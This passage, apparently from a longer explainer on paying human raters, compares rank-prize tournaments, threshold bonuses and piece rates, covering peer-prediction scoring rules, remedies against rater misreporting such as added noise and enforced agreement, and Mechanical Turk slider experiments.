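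sensitivity = change in average score per unit of effort / standard deviation of the score

A more sensitive score allows smaller prizes to produce the same effort, at least until the prizes only just compensate raters for that effort.

With a single prize, one of the two raters gets nothing for $10 worth of work. A rater whose utility is the square root of the amount she receives would value an even chance of $22 or nothing at only $5.50, so she would refuse the job. Zhang and Schoenebeck therefore work out the cheapest set of prizes for different attitudes to money.

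| What raters care about | Cheapest prizes |
|---|---|
| Average pay only | One prize for the top rank, or several equal prizes if one would not cover the raters' effort |
| Average pay, with a particular dislike of earning less than their effort costs them | Nothing for the lowest ranks, the cost of effort for the middle ranks and a bonus for first place |
| Money, but with each extra dollar worth less than the last | Nothing below a certain rank, then prizes that rise with rank |

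An employer may need to offer more than one prize even when raters care only about their average pay. In another example from Zhang and Schoenebeck, an employer wants $10 worth of effort from each of ten raters. A single $80 prize would produce that effort, but each rater would expect to earn only $8, so none would take part. A larger single prize would make them work harder than the employer wants, so the employer does better by dividing $100 equally among several top ranks. Zhang and Schoenebeck expect employers to need many prizes in practice, because crowd workers tend to dislike risk and labelling tasks are rarely extremely difficult.

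They tested the theory by simulating 52 identical raters, using error rates from people who had assessed chemical compounds and tweets. Rank prizes cost much less than linear pay at every level of effort, and often no more than the cost of the effort. When scores had no lower limit, linear pay sometimes cost hundreds or thousands of times as much as the effort.

Linear pay looks especially expensive in this comparison because it pays raters for every point above the lowest possible score. In the example with scores of 9.9 and 10, an employer could pay nothing for scores below 9 and slightly more than $10 for each point above 9. Each rater would receive about $10, so paying both would cost no more than the $22 tournament. Rank prizes have a clearer advantage when the employer doesn't know which scores to expect, as may happen with a new peer-prediction rule.

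The simulated raters are also equally skilled, so each has a fair chance of winning. In a real group, a few experts might win every prize, and the others would soon have little reason to try.

Rank prizes also tempt raters to misreport in ways that make their scores lower on average but more variable, as *Spot Check Equivalence* warns. Zhang and Schoenebeck suggest adding random noise to every score before ranking the raters. The noise makes the extra variation less useful, while the lower average still hurts the dishonest rater. They prove that enough noise restores the incentive to report honestly when the winner takes the whole prize and scores follow a bell curve.

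In many of the simulations, noise five times as large as the scores' natural variation was enough. That much noise cuts sensitivity to about a fifth, so where a single prize was the cheapest choice, that prize has to be about five times as large. Even after this correction, rank prizes cost less than linear pay in the simulations. However, raters may find it hard to accept that an employer deliberately added luck to their pay.

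### When threshold bonuses keep reports honest

Dividing a fixed pool among everyone above a threshold gives raters another reason to misreport. Suppose ten raters choose answer A or B for one output, and those who match a later check split $1,000. Nine choose A, and the tenth thinks A has an 80% chance of being right. Choosing A gives her an 80% chance of $100, worth $80 on average, while choosing B gives her a 20% chance of the whole $1,000, worth $200 on average.

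Promising each successful rater a fixed $100 removes this temptation. The bill then depends on how many succeed, but it can't exceed $1,000, so the employer can still stay within a budget.

Even a fixed bonus can reward dishonesty if the score behind it is complicated. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) show in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that preventing this requires an honest rater to be at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given cut-off. Any payment that rises with the score, including a threshold bonus, is then safe. Chen and colleagues' ranking rule meets this condition.

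Ordinary golden questions meet this condition if the answer key is sound and each question counts equally. A rater who answers honestly has the best chance of getting each question right, and so the best chance of reaching any given total.

Most peer-prediction scores need further assumptions. For example, the Peer Truth Serum gives more points for matching a peer on a rare grade. In the earlier batch, where 80% of outputs were acceptable, raters therefore get the highest score on an item when they match on "unacceptable". Two honest raters who are each right 90% of the time do this on 17% of items, while a rater who always says "unacceptable" matches an honest peer on 26%. Her average score is much lower than an honest rater's, but she is more likely to get the highest score on any one item. If a bonus required that score on a single item, she would have a better chance of earning it by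 lying.

One remedy is to turn the score into a lottery. The employer rescales it to lie between 0 and 1, then gives the rater full marks with that probability and zero otherwise. Her chance of full marks then depends only on her average score, so she again does best by grading honestly. But the added luck hides much of the difference between good and bad work. Zhang and colleagues recover some of the lost sensitivity by splitting the items into groups and running a lottery for each group.

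They also propose a rule for yes-or-no grades called enforced agreement. The employer decides in advance how many grades of each kind a rater's record should contain. Suppose the employer sets 50 of each, and the rater marks 60 outputs acceptable and 40 unacceptable. Before comparing her grades with a peer's, the employer picks ten of the 60 at random and changes them to unacceptable. She therefore gains nothing by calling more outputs acceptable than she believes are.

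In most of the tests with two possible grades, enforcing an even split gave more sensitive scores than the other rules that meet the honesty condition. With three or more grades, enforced agreement still rewards honesty on average but no longer guarantees that reward under a threshold bonus. It also doesn't stop raters from all judging by length.

### Tournaments and piece rates on Mechanical Turk

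Experiments with crowd workers give less reason to favour tournaments. In three studies, 874 workers on Mechanical Turk moved as many on-screen sliders to the midpoint as they could. In the first study, 149 workers spent two minutes earning a piece rate of $0.02 per slider and another two minutes competing against one opponent for $1. The two schemes cost about the same per worker, $0.55 for the piece rate and $0.58 for the tournament. Workers completed an average of 27.64 sliders under the piece rate and 27.65 in the tournament.

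The slider task favors piece rates more than the simulations did. A count of completed sliders starts at zero and measures output directly, so a piece rate wastes little money on points that workers would have earned without trying. Ratings are harder to measure, and rank prizes might work better for them. Carpenter and colleagues found that a $25 prize made students produce more envelopes when an outsider judged the work. But the prize added about $3 per student to the cost, so their experiment does not show that a tournament gets more work from the same budget.

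The other two Mechanical Turk studies tested how workers respond to seeing how they are doing against an opponent. In the second, 331 workers competed for three minutes against the record of an earlier participant, and only some could see the opponent's running total. Workers who saw the total of a middling or strong opponent were more likely to quit than those who saw no total. Those who saw a weak opponent's total did not quit more often, but they completed fewer sliders, presumably because they knew they were winning. Showing the total lowered average output, although the overall fall was not statistically significant for workers with a strong opponent.

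In the third study, with 394 workers, some faced an opponent who had done about as well as they had in a practice round. These workers also completed fewer sliders than workers who could not see their opponent's total, partly because more of them quit.

These contests lasted only a few minutes and had two contestants each, while raters may share a pool with dozens of others for weeks. Moving sliders also takes speed rather than judgement. In a laboratory experiment by Bracha and Fershtman, people in a tournament worked harder than those on a piece rate but put less thought into the work, which suggests that tournaments may suit grading less well than they suit slider tasks.

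An employer can award rank prizes without showing raters a leaderboard. Raters can learn from their own results on checked items and from explanations of their mistakes, and find out their rank only when the employer pays the prizes.
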